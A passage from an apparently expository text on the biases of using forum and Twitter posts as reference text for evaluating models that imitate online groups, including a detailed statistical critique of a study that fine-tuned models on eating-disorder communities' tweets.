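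A researcher can instead ask members of the group an open-ended question. Each person gives one answer and can say whether they belong to the group. But this method has the costs and social desirability bias of any survey, and some respondents have a language model write their answers. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier estimate that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a model for a summarising task, and another that AI wrote about 30 percent of the open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys after ChatGPT's release. Even in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers about this problem, 9 of 155 respondents admitted to using AI for parts of their answers.

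Some reference text is written by outsiders imitating the group, for example when a researcher asks Democrats to write what a Republican would. This text shows how outsiders imagine the group, so a model that matches it may have learned a stereotype. A collection of ordinary posts can also include outsiders' writing, because most forums let anyone post.

### From a population to a collection of posts

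Many people in a population never use the platform a researcher collects text from. In 2019, 22 percent of American adults used Twitter, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter echo chamber?*, and they were on average younger, more Democratic and more likely to have a degree than other Americans. Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, has even younger users. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports that 44 percent of them are between 18 and 29 and 61 percent are men.

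Such differences don't always extend to opinions. Twitter users were somewhat more likely than other adults to think that immigrants strengthen the country, but the two groups had similar views on several other subjects (Price, 2019, *New Data from Pew Research on Adult Users of Twitter*).

Most people who use a platform write very little on it. In the data Price describes, the most active 10 percent of American Twitter users wrote 80 percent of American tweets. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* reports that in the summer of 2021, the most active 25 percent of users wrote 97 percent of the tweets, while the median user among the rest wrote none in a month.

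A small share of commenters also writes most of the comments on Reddit. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) counted every comment posted on the site in 2021. In a given month, 20 percent of commenters wrote 84 percent of the comments, and about half wrote only one. Comments were more unevenly distributed among commenters in larger forums. These figures exclude people who only read.

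Some forums depend less on a few frequent posters. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted posts by 89,346 people, who averaged 1.53 each, and only 32 posted more than 50 times. *Posting Patterns of Members of Parental Subreddits* (2025) found that 60 percent of users across 55 parenting forums had posted once. Both studies counted posts that start a discussion and left out the comments below them, which may partly explain why their findings differ from those of Machado and colleagues. In such forums a few enthusiasts can't dominate the text, but someone who posts once may do so at an untypical moment, such as during a crisis with a child.

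Posts also disappear after people write them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how members of *r/ADHD*, a large forum on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, describe managing their time around digital technology. The paper reports how many posts remained after each step of the study.

| Step | Posts left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of the forum, January 2020 to November 2025 | 815,506 | 100% |
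| Without posts marked "deleted" or "removed" | 459,095 | 56% |
| With a keyword on time management and one on digital technology | 20,185 | 2.5% |
| Relevant to the research question | 5,379 | 0.7% |

Authors or moderators had removed 44 percent of the posts before the researchers applied their own filters. Many were presumably spam. Others may have been confessions that the author regretted or posts that broke the forum's rules. In a forum about a dangerous behaviour, the rule-breaking posts could be the most revealing.

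Liu and colleagues' keyword and relevance filters suit their question, but other filters favour a certain style of writing whatever the question is. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) kept 3.53 million of 4.70 million posts from 47 mental-health forums after removing deleted posts, duplicates and the shortest tenth. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), which tests how well models match 6,919 subreddits, kept only posts with at least ten comments and based each subreddit's profile on its 50 most upvoted posts. That profile describes what the subreddit rewards, so it could miss an opinion that many members share but that gets few upvotes.

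In Pew Research Center's Twitter data, only 14 percent of the most active users' tweets were original, and the rest were mostly reposts and replies. A study that keeps only original tweets, as Chu and colleagues' did, therefore leaves out most of what these users post.

### When a tenth of the members write most of the text

Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and every post expresses its author's view. The 100 most active members write 80 percent of the posts, and 70 percent of those members support a proposal. Only 30 percent of the other 900 support it.

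| | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Among members | 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% | 34% |
| Among posts | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% | 62% |

Two thirds of the members oppose the proposal, yet most of the posts support it. The error is

(heavy posters' share of the text − their share of the members) × difference in support,

which is (0.8 − 0.1) × 40, or 28 percentage points. Collecting more posts doesn't reduce it.

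An evaluator who uses these posts as the standard will score the wrong model higher. On the match score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, a model that reproduces the posts' 62 percent gets a perfect 1, while one that reproduces the members' real 34 percent gets 0.76.

The biases that Blair and colleagues estimated for surveys on political topics were typically smaller than 10 points. The error in this example would stay below 10 points only if heavy posters and other members differed by less than about 14 points, as they often may. Pew Research Center found that Twitter users who tweeted at least 20 times a month resembled the rest in most basic characteristics and attitudes. The main exception was age. Of the heavy users, 44 percent were under 30, compared with 20 percent of the others. Heavy users were also much more likely to use the site to express opinions (77 percent against 29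 percent). The error is therefore probably small on many subjects and larger where opinion varies with age or where people with strong views post most.

Researchers can reduce the problem by taking one post from each author, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) did in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. If 300 of the 900 less active members in the example had posted, this method would lower the estimate from 62 to 40 percent. It would still miss the opinions of the 600 who wrote nothing. The estimate comes this close to 34 percent only because the example assumes that the silent members think like the occasional posters.

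Votes can partly represent readers who don't comment. Lin and Wei estimate a forum's opinion from the upvotes that competing comments received. Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Lin and Wei infer the two counts from the score and the share of upvotes for the whole post. But Reddit doesn't show who voted, and voters may not belong to the group.

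### How researchers decide who belongs

When nobody has asked the writers whether they belong to a group, researchers infer it from behaviour. Chu and colleagues linked Twitter users who reposted one another and used an algorithm to find densely linked clusters. They named each cluster after what its members mostly discussed. Reposting shows whom people pay attention to, and usually whom they agree with. But a campaigner who reposts advice on starving to condemn it could end up in the cluster that promotes it, and someone who never reposts belongs to no cluster.

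The rule used by He and colleagues classifies users' politics by the news outlets they shared, so it can misplace a conservative who links to liberal newspapers mainly to attack them. It also leaves out everyone who shares no news, and these people may care less about politics than those who share it.

The simplest rule treats everyone who writes in a forum as a member of the group. *Among Us* (2025) counted people as part of a conspiracy-theory group if they had made even one comment in r/conspiracy, which would include someone who came only to argue. To check whether involvement mattered, the study split these users into four levels of activity, from a single comment to 100 or more. Using features of their language, a program could distinguish users at each level from other Reddit users about equally well. The one-time commenters were evidently not a random sample of Reddit users, although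 this doesn't show that they believed in conspiracy theories.

Chambers and Kelley read a sample of posts from autism forums and found mislabelled authors. Several older posts came from people who were writing about an autistic relative and did not describe themselves as autistic. The researchers removed posts that combined a word about autism with a phrase such as "my daughter", knowing that this would miss some posts by relatives and discard some by autistic people writing about their families. They call the remaining authors "likely-autistic".

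Mislabelling makes groups look more alike. If 10 percent of the "liberal" posts come from conservatives and 10 percent of the "conservative" posts come from liberals, the difference between the two collections is 80 percent of the real one (0.9 − 0.1), so a real gap of 40 points appears as 32. An evaluator would then conclude that a model with the correct 40-point gap exaggerates the difference.

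These rules can identify online communities reasonably well, but they identify demographic groups poorly. Chambers and Kelley knew little about the ages, regions or command of English of the people whose writing they used. If young men are overrepresented in a set of pseudonymous posts, a researcher can't give their writing less weight, as a pollster would with survey answers, because nobody knows which posts they wrote. r/ADHD has about two million members, but many people with ADHD have never joined it, and people without ADHD can join.

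Pew Research Center avoided this problem by asking survey respondents for their Twitter names. It received 1,026 valid names, so it knew the age and politics of the people who wrote the tweets. But this method requires running a survey first, which removes most of the savings that make text attractive.

Whether the text is biased also depends on what the model is supposed to resemble. If it should resemble the conversation that a visitor to the forum would read, the text should represent members in proportion to how much they write, which excludes silent readers. Calling the text "unbiased" is then fairly reasonable, apart from the effects of filters and mislabelling. But a questionnaire given to a model trained on such text measures the attitudes that dominate the conversation, so it can't show what share of the members have an eating disorder.

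### What people write under a pseudonym

The best argument for using posts is that people chose the subject and the words themselves instead of answering an interviewer, so they could raise things that a questionnaire's designer had not thought of. In r/ADHD, Liu and colleagues found people who felt guilty about lost time and worn out by maintaining their planning apps, feelings that a survey about hours of screen time would not have recorded.

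Reddit users also write under pseudonyms, and some create a "throwaway" account for a single embarrassing post. Liu and colleagues chose Reddit partly because they think its pseudonymity helps people write candidly about stigmatised conditions. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, cite a 2014 study by De Choudhury and De when describing forums where anonymity lets people disclose things they can't disclose elsewhere.

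Many people are willing to write about mental illness under a pseudonym. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) gathered 3,342,335 posts published in mental-health communities between January 2023 and January 2026. It is harder to establish how much these people leave out, because researchers seldom have anything to check a pseudonymous post against. By contrast, the survey researchers who caught graduates misreporting their marks could check the university's records.

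Pseudonyms also don't remove the audience, and Blair and colleagues' account of the bias depends on there being one. A pseudonym protects the author from an employer or a parent, but other forum members still read the post and can vote it down, and moderators can delete it. Machado and colleagues note that some subreddits only accept posts from people who already have enough upvotes from elsewhere on the site.

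This audience may prefer the opposite of what an interviewer would. In a community that celebrates extreme thinness, members may exaggerate how little they eat to gain approval, while the same people might deny on a clinic's questionnaire that anything is wrong. Their posts would then overstate how disordered their eating is, and the survey would understate it.

Throwaway accounts also make it harder to count people and follow them over time. A researcher who takes one post per account will count a person with three accounts three times, and a researcher who runs a long-term study will lose people who keep changing names.

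### Posts that a machine wrote

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of forum posts has come from language models. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on long posts and comments in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and counted only those the detector scored as almost certainly machine-written. They found little machine-written text overall. The highest monthly share of comments was 8.46 percent, in r/teenagers, and r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had hardly any.

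More recent figures are higher. Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension saw between April and June 2026. On Reddit, it flagged 11.6 percent of the posts that start a discussion and classified 98.1 percent of replies as human (PPC Land, *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*). It flagged 3 percent of Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words and 13 percent of longer ones (The Decoder, *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*). Pangram's chief executive told the news site 404 Media that the real rates are probably higher, because people who install an AI detector tend to avoid AI-written posts (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*).

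The low figure for replies may partly reflect the difficulty of detecting AI in them. Ibrahim and Zaki had four models write Reddit posts and comments and tested whether detectors could tell these from human ones. Their main detector did well on posts from all four models but little better than guessing on comments from three of them. They estimate that the share of machine-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums from 2021–22 to 2024–25. The extra rise was 3 to 5 points in forums where people seek support, such as those on grief. These figures are differences between forums, so the overall share could be considerably higher.

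Text from the wider web is no safer as a sample of human writing. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for detectors' mistakes, included other languages, and estimated the share at about 24 percent in August 2026, rising by 8 percentage points a year.

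AI-written posts make the reference text more similar to the output of the models that researchers compare with it. Suppose anger makes up 60 percent of the emotion in members' own posts and 40 percent in AI-written ones. If AI wrote 11.6 percent of the collection, the measured share of anger falls to 57.7 percent. This error is so far much smaller than the error heavy posters can cause, but it is growing, and it tends to make models look better than they are.

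Common filters increase the share of AI-written posts in a collection. Researchers who discard replies and short texts keep the posts that AI is most likely to have written. Detectors also treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, so a filter that keeps the most predictable posts, like the one Chu and colleagues used, would favour AI text in a newer collection. The tweets they collected date from October 2022 to March 2023, when there was little AI text, but Lin and Wei's data run to September 2025.

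Deleting every text that an AI detector flags can itself introduce bias. Chambers and Kelley ran a 2019 OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9 percent of the posts by likely-autistic authors and 1.5 percent of the others. After they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written, and the detector is old. At these rates the deletions would barely change a collection, but a stricter detector with the same tendency would remove more posts by the group that the researcher wants to study.

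A researcher can avoid the problem by using only text from before December 2022, but that text contains nothing about later events, and the group may have changed since.

### Using posts about illness without asking

Survey respondents agree to take part, but the author of a post usually never learns that a researcher has used it. Chambers and Kelley's university did not require an ethics review for public Reddit posts, but the two researchers kept their data private because someone could use it to identify autistic people. They describe an earlier project in which Jaiswal and Washington trained a program to recognise autistic Twitter users from their tweets. Jaiswal and Washington later acknowledged that the users had not explicitly consented, and deleted the data and the models.

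Ibrahim and Zaki never requested authors' names, and they kept only the forum, month, length and detector score of each text. They also chose not to follow individual accounts, because some of their forums were for grieving people, abuse survivors and people in crisis, who might be identifiable from their posts. Without following accounts, researchers can't take one post per author, so protecting members can make it harder to represent them evenly.

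Pew Research Center compared what Twitter users believed about their privacy settings with the actual settings, and found that 83 percent of those who thought their account was private or weren't sure had a public one. The usual defence of reusing posts, that people chose to publish them, may not hold for these users.

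## A full text comparison: six online diet and body-image communities

The result of a text-based evaluation depends on the reference text, what the researchers ask the model to write, and how they score it. In a study presented at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025, Chu and colleagues scored models of six Twitter communities in several ways, and the details affect how much their results prove.

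### From 402 clusters to six communities

The 2.6 million tweets came from a keyword search on eating disorders, dieting and body image. Chu and colleagues used an algorithm to group the users by who reposted whom, which produced 402 clusters. They kept the 20 largest, which contained about 70 percent of the tweets and 40 percent of the users. OpenAI's GPT-4 then summarised 200 random posts from each cluster in one sentence. The researchers merged clusters with similar summaries and dropped three on unrelated subjects. In an earlier paper on the same tweets, *How Effective Are Large Language Models in Community Diagnosis?* (2024), Chu, He and colleagues concede that summarising a sample of posts is a rough way to profile a cluster.

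| Community | Users | Tweets collected | Tweets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 84,800 | 1,031,000 | 10,000 |
| Keto and diet | 34,500 | 128,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 32,500 | 66,000 | 10,000 |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 21,900 | 33,000 | 2,900 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 17,600 | 302,000 | 10,000 |
| Body image | 15,500 | 40,000 | 3,300 |

The six communities overlap. Three of them discuss keto diets, which cut out most carbohydrates. The pro-eating-disorder community combines four clusters. Two of these, which together hold 17 percent of its users, include many posts in Spanish or Portuguese.

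Chu and colleagues removed reposts and replies, then stripped links, hashtags and emojis from the remaining tweets. If a community had more than 10,000 tweets left, they kept the 10,000 with the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They kept all the original tweets from the anti-eating-disorder and body-image communities, which each had fewer than 10,000.

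Chu and colleagues describe the most predictable tweets as the highest in quality, but these tweets may not be typical of their communities. BERTweet, the model used to measure perplexity, was trained on English tweets. Selecting tweets by its scores probably removed most of the Spanish and Portuguese posts, along with much of the slang and deliberate misspelling that such communities use to avoid moderators. Advertisements are easier to predict, and the example tweet that Chu and colleagues print from the weight-loss-drug community reads like an advertisement for diet pills. By their count, none of that community's 10,000 tweets names either of the two weight-loss drugs on their list of topics. They explain that most such words were in the hashtags they had removed.

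### Training the models and choosing a baseline

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama-3 for each community. Each tweet became a training example, with an instruction such as "What would you tweet?" and the tweet as the correct response. The researchers added 52,000 examples of other tasks so that the model would still follow ordinary instructions. The community's tweets made up between 5 and 16 percent of the training examples.

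They then asked each model for 400 tweets on each of 27 topics, including anorexia, binge eating and working out, which made 10,800 synthetic tweets per community. Chu and colleagues had noticed in the earlier paper that the tweets were too similar in meaning when the prompt didn't name a topic.

Chu and colleagues' baseline was a model without fine-tuning. Its prompt contained an instruction to write like a member of the community and 250 of the community's tweets, each cut off after 20 tokens (about 15 words). The 250 were supposed to include every tweet that mentioned the requested topic, with the rest chosen at random. But the six sets of reference tweets, about 46,000 tweets in total, contain only 79 mentions of the 27 topics. Nearly all the examples were therefore random, even though the prompt described them as the community's tweets about the topic.

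The baseline model therefore learned from 250 fragments with a misleading label, whereas a fine-tuned model had learned from thousands of complete tweets. If the fine-tuned model does better, the reason may be the fine-tuning, the larger number of examples or the baseline's cut-off sentences. A fairer baseline would use full-length tweets and describe them correctly. That was harder in 2024, when Llama-3's context window held only about 8,000 tokens, but many current models could fit all 10,000 tweets in one prompt.

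### Whether a classifier recognises the community

An *origin classifier* is a program trained on human text to predict which group a text came from. If it assigns synthetic tweets to the correct community as often as real ones, the language model has learned at least some of what distinguishes the communities.

Chu and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning another copy of Llama-3 on about 3,000 human tweets from each community. They held back 5 percent of the tweets, about 900, for testing. The classifier identified the right community for 74 percent of these, compared with 17 percent for random guessing among six. It was right for 75 percent of the fine-tuned models' tweets and 59 percent of the baseline's.

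The fine-tuned models' result is strong because it matches the result for human tweets, which is a realistic target here. With 900 test tweets, the 74 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the one-point difference is not meaningful. The models also wrote about the same 27 topics for every community, which should have made it harder to identify a tweet's community by its subject.

However, a high score doesn't show that the tweets are typical. If a third of a community's members use a certain slang word, a model that put the word in every tweet would be easier to recognise than the members. The classifier and the fine-tuned models had also learned from many of the same tweets, so a model that repeated its training examples would have an advantage over the human tweets in the test, which were new to the classifier.

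The advantage over the baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. In the earlier paper, Chu and colleagues gave the untrained model only the community's name and a description written by GPT-4.

| | Baseline given a description | Baseline given 250 shortened tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Human tweets recognised | 80% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned models' tweets recognised | 81% | 75% |
| Baseline's tweets recognised | 27% | 59% |

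The two papers used separately trained classifiers, which may explain why recognition of human tweets differs between them. Still, a few thousand words of real examples closed more than half of the gap between the baseline and the fine-tuned models, even though the examples were poorly presented.

### The Fréchet distance between two clouds of tweets

The origin classifier relies on features that separate the six communities, so it may not use features they share. To compare the tweets' overall content, Chu and colleagues embedded each tweet with BERTweet and measured the Fréchet distance between the human and synthetic collections.

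Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced this use of the distance to judge computer-generated images. They called it the Fréchet Inception Distance because a network named Inception supplied the embeddings. The calculation summarises each collection by its average embedding, m, and its covariance matrix, C, which records how much the numbers in the embeddings vary and which ones vary together. The formula is

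d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ ),

where Tr means adding up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The first part measures how far apart the centres of the two clouds are, and the second measures how much their spreads differ. Researchers normally report d² itself, although they call it a distance.

If each text had only one number instead of hundreds, the formula would reduce to

d² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

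Suppose the human texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the synthetic texts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The result is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The difference in means contributes 1, because the synthetic texts are about something else, and the difference in standard deviations contributes 0.25, because they vary less. You can't tell from the total alone which problem a model has, since synthetic texts with the right mean and a standard deviation of about 2.12 would also score 1.25.

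The table gives the distances from each community's human tweets, with those for the earlier baseline. Lower is closer.

| Community | Fine-tuned model | Baseline given 250 shortened tweets | Baseline given a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 0.48 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| Body image | 0.37 | 1.42 | 1.91 |
| Keto and diet | 0.51 | 1.05 | 1.78 |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
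| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 0.54 | 1.19 | 1.93 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 0.40 | 1.04 | 1.96 |

The fine-tuned model was closer to the human-written text in every community, and the newer baseline was 1.9 to 3.8 times as far from it. In five communities, real tweets in the prompt helped the baseline more than a description did, but they made it worse in the pro-eating-disorder community.

Selecting predictable tweets for the reference text may not have made the models look much closer to it. Language models tend to write predictable text, so the selection could have made the reference easier to match. But the two communities whose tweets were not selected this way have distances of 0.37 and 0.52, which are no larger on average than those of the other four (0.40 to 0.54). The selection may still have changed what the reference text represents.

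### How far to trust the distance

There is good evidence that the Fréchet distance usually ranks collections of text correctly by similarity. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (Kour, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) tested this by mixing two sets of short human-written texts in known proportions. For example, a mixture with 40 percent of its texts from one set should be closer to a mixture with 50 percent than to one with 90 percent. The Fréchet distance got 81 to 97 percent of such comparisons right, depending on the texts and the size of the steps between mixtures.

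The distance can still miss large differences, because it uses only the average and the covariance. These fully describe a collection if its embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve). *FLD+* (2024) gives an example in which a single Gaussian cloud and a mixture of four have the same average and covariance, so the distance between them is 0. The same could happen with a community that has two opposing camps. If half the members' tweets score −1 on some feature and the other half +1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A model whose tweets mostly lie around 0, with the same standard deviation, would match both values even though it represented neither camp.

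The number of texts also affects the result. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that a score from a limited sample differs systematically from the true value, and that this can reverse a ranking because the size of the error can depend on the model. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial example with 2,048-dimensional embeddings in which samples of 50,000 consistently gave the wrong order. Kour and colleagues found that most measures came close to their long-run value with only about 1,000 texts on the human-written texts they studied. They also found that the Fréchet distance is too high when one collection is much larger than the other.

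In Chu and colleagues' study, the synthetic collections were more than three times as large as the human ones for the body-image and anti-eating-disorder communities, and about the same size for the rest. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from the values 0.40 and 0.52 that the weight-loss-drug model is better than the anti-eating-disorder one. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the baseline within a single community is safer, because both are measured against the same reference tweets and the gaps are large.

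The distance and the origin classifier can also favour different models. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) found this in *RedditPersona*, when they trained a small model on comments from 112 subreddits about city life. They sorted the same users into communities in five ways and trained a version of the model for each. They measured how easily a classifier could tell which community a synthetic comment was written for, and how close the synthetic comments were to real ones on MAUVE, which compares two collections of embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1.

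| How the researchers grouped the users | Community recognisable (guessing: about 0.10) | Similarity to real comments (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|
| By subreddit | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| By links between users in the same subreddits | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| By links and similar writing | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| By who replied to whom | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| By similar writing | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The easier it was to recognise the community, the less the comments resembled real ones. Ghaffari and colleagues trained their classifier on synthetic comments, so it shows whether the model writes differently for each community, but not whether those differences match the ones between the real communities. Chu and colleagues trained theirs on human tweets, which makes it a better test of that match. Their fine-tuned models beat the baseline on both measures, so they found no conflict between the two, but the *RedditPersona*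 results are a reason to report both.

### Emotion and toxicity

To compare emotions, Chu and colleagues used the same match score as He and colleagues, again with eleven emotions. In most communities, the fine-tuned model's mix of emotions was closer to the human mix than the baseline's was.

Chu and colleagues measured toxicity, meaning hostile or abusive language, with Detoxify, a program that gives each tweet a score from 0 to 1. In most communities the fine-tuned model's scores were again distributed more like the human ones. They left out every tweet that scored below 0.05, to reduce noise, so the comparison can miss a difference in how often the model and the community write abusive tweets. For example, if 30 percent of a community's tweets scored above 0.05 but only 5 percent of the model's did, the remaining scores could still have the same distribution.

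The most toxic tweets came from the anti-eating-disorder community, which often attacks people who promote eating disorders. Calm, friendly advice on how to eat dangerously little would get a low toxicity score. Toxicity scores therefore can't show whether a model reproduces the most worrying content in these communities, and Chu and colleagues had human readers judge harm separately.

### What the human readers decided

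An expert in eating disorders on social media read 300 pairs of tweets, 50 for each community. Each pair contained one tweet from the fine-tuned model and one from the baseline, on the same topic. The expert chose the tweet that fitted the community better, based on its use of the group's language, its themes, its capitalisation and whether it made sense. The expert chose the fine-tuned model's tweet in 225 pairs (75 percent). In the earlier paper, which used a weaker baseline, the fine-tuned model's tweet was chosen in 274 of 300 pairs (91 percent).

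With 300 pairs, the margin of error on the 75 percent is about 5 points, so chance doesn't explain the preference. That margin doesn't account for differences between experts, which can't be estimated from a single reader. The expert also never had to choose between a synthetic tweet and a human one, so the result shows which model was better but not whether either was convincing.

Two annotators with expertise in eating disorders then checked 360 tweets for harm, defined as promoting or glorifying unhealthy dieting or treating bodies as objects. For each community, 20 tweets were written by people, 20 by the baseline and 20 by the fine-tuned model. The annotators sorted the harmful tweets into three categories: objectifying bodies, relationship to food and exercise, and self-disclosure.

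Chu and colleagues report the annotators' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.384 for whether a tweet was harmful and 0.519 for the category, which Chu and colleagues call fair to moderate. Suppose each annotator called 15 percent of the tweets harmful. They would agree on 74.5 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.384 would mean that they agreed on about 84 percent. Most of that would be agreement that a tweet was harmless. They would both call 26 tweets harmful and disagree about 56.

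In the study, the two annotators agreed on a harm category for 34 of the 360 tweets. That is too few to support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that the fine-tuned models reproduced the mix of harm categories better than the baseline. The 34 tweets are split among three sources, about 11 each, and a percentage based on 11 tweets can have a margin of error of about 30 points. Each community averages fewer than two harmful tweets per source, which is also too few to tell whether the pro-eating-disorder model reproduces the harm in that community.

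### Floor and ceiling

Nearly all these results show that the fine-tuned models did better than a baseline. Judging whether they were close to the communities requires two more scores: the *floor*, which unrelated or random text would get, and the *ceiling*, which a second sample of the group's own text would get. Even two samples of tweets by the same people differ a little, so no model can reasonably be expected to do better than the ceiling.

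With both scores, a reader can work out how far along the range a model lies:

position = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On the origin classifier, the floor is 0.17 and the ceiling is 0.74, the score for human tweets. The fine-tuned models scored 0.75, which is 102 percent of the way from floor to ceiling, or level with the humans. The baseline scored 0.59, or 74 percent of the way, which is much better than the study's phrase "performs poorly" suggests.

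Chu and colleagues give no floor or ceiling for judging their Fréchet distances. Suppose two random halves of the pro-eating-disorder tweets were 0.05 apart (the floor) and tweets about unrelated subjects were 1.30 away (the ceiling). The fine-tuned model's distance of 0.48 would then be about 34 percent of the way from floor to ceiling. But if the anti-eating-disorder community's tweets were only 0.40 away, they would resemble the pro-eating-disorder tweets more closely than the output of the model trained to imitate them. Chu and colleagues could have checked for this by reporting the distances between the six human collections, which would have required no new data.

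| Measure | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Origin classifier | 0.17, from guessing | 0.74, from human tweets held back for testing |
| Fréchet distance | Missing | Missing |
| Emotion | Missing | Missing |
| Toxicity | Missing | Missing |
| Expert's choice | Missing; 50% only means that neither model is better | Missing; the pairs contained no human tweets |
| Harm labels | Missing | Human tweets labelled, but too few to use |

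The ceiling for the Fréchet distance would have been simple to calculate. Kour and colleagues, whose software Chu and colleagues used, calculated it by repeatedly drawing two random samples from the same collection and averaging the distances between them. They then fine-tuned models step by step on news headlines and on questions from bank customers, generating about 1,000 texts after each step. The Fréchet distance still separated the synthetic texts from the originals after many rounds of training. So fine-tuning can bring a model much closer to a group's text and still leave a measurable gap.

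Chu and colleagues call their models "high-fidelity" representations of the communities, but their evidence supports a more limited claim. The models' tweets show the features that distinguish one community from another about as reliably as human tweets do, and their overall content is closer to the community's than that of a weak baseline. How close it is in absolute terms remains unknown.

### Different topics and the risk of copying

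A program that repeated the reference tweets at random would score extremely well on every automatic measure. Its output would have a Fréchet distance close to 0 and match the tweets in emotion and toxicity, and the origin classifier would label it correctly. But the program would be useless for predicting what the community might write about a new topic. A text-based evaluation therefore needs a check for copying.

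Chu and colleagues argue, mainly from their choice of topics, that the models had to extrapolate and could not simply replicate the reference tweets, which hardly mention the 27 topics. But a prompt about a new topic doesn't stop a model from repeating an old tweet. In one of their own examples, the baseline was asked to write a tweet about extreme diets as a member of the body-image community. Its tweet began with the same two sentences as a human tweet printed elsewhere in the paper. That human tweet is about loving one's body and doesn't mention diets.

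Chu and colleagues also compared each synthetic tweet with the most similar human tweet using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "We walk to the park every morning" and "we drive to the park every evening" share five words in order (we, to, the, park, every) out of seven, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. A score of 1 means an exact copy. They plotted the distribution of these scores for both kinds of synthetic tweets. They also compared the synthetic tweets with each other to see whether a model kept repeating itself. These checks can find copied wording, but a copy that replaces most words with synonyms would get a low score.

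A stronger safeguard would be to train the model on one part of the human tweets and compare its output with the other part. Chu and colleagues used the same tweets for training and as the reference, whereas Ghaffari and colleagues set aside 20 percent of their conversations before training. Comparing the two parts of the human tweets with each other would also have supplied the missing ceiling.

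Another problem is that the models had to write about anorexia or binge eating, which the human tweets almost never mention. Even a perfect imitation of how members discuss anorexia would be some distance from their ordinary tweets. A model that ignored the requested topic and produced a typical training tweet would get a better score. Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage could come from ignoring the topic, since they had learned from thousands of tweets paired with instructions that named no topic. Comparing the models' tweets with human tweets on the same topics would settle the question, but the reference text contains too few such tweets. Chu and colleagues could perhaps have recovered some by keeping the hashtags.

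### Training a model to repeat harmful talk

Chu and colleagues name several limits of their study. Online communities change, so a model trained on tweets from one winter may soon be out of date. The model's tweets on new topics may not match what members would write, and the features they measured may miss subtler parts of how people communicate. Doctors have historically under-diagnosed eating disorders in Black and Hispanic adolescents, and the data could contain the same bias.

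To represent these communities accurately, a model has to reproduce their harmful messages, so a safer model would score worse on this test. Chu and colleagues say they trained the models only to show that the method works, and they urge anyone who repeats the study to use extreme caution. They offer the synthetic tweets only to researchers who make a detailed request.

The people who wrote the training tweets also face risks. Many of the tweets disclose diagnoses or personal struggles, and often their writers believed their accounts were anonymous. Chu and colleagues anonymised the tweets before training but warn that someone could still work out a user's identity, or use the models' output for targeted advertising. They also applied an eating-disorder questionnaire to a model of a whole community, and a platform that did the same could end up banning members who are not ill. Chu and colleagues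 recommend that human moderators review any decision based on the models.

Training on ordinary posts can have side effects too. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and others fine-tuned on the same amount of text from Reddit. Both sets gave less truthful answers on a standard test and scored worse when another model judged how safe and acceptable the values in their answers were. A model that has learned to write like a forum may therefore give worse answers to unrelated questions, and if it endorses a false or dangerous claim, that may not reflect the community's beliefs.

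## Matching what a group writes about and the emotions it expresses

Members of a group can write about similar topics, take the same side and express similar emotions. A model may reproduce one of these patterns and get the others wrong, so a single score for matching the group can hide a serious fault.

### Subject, position and feeling

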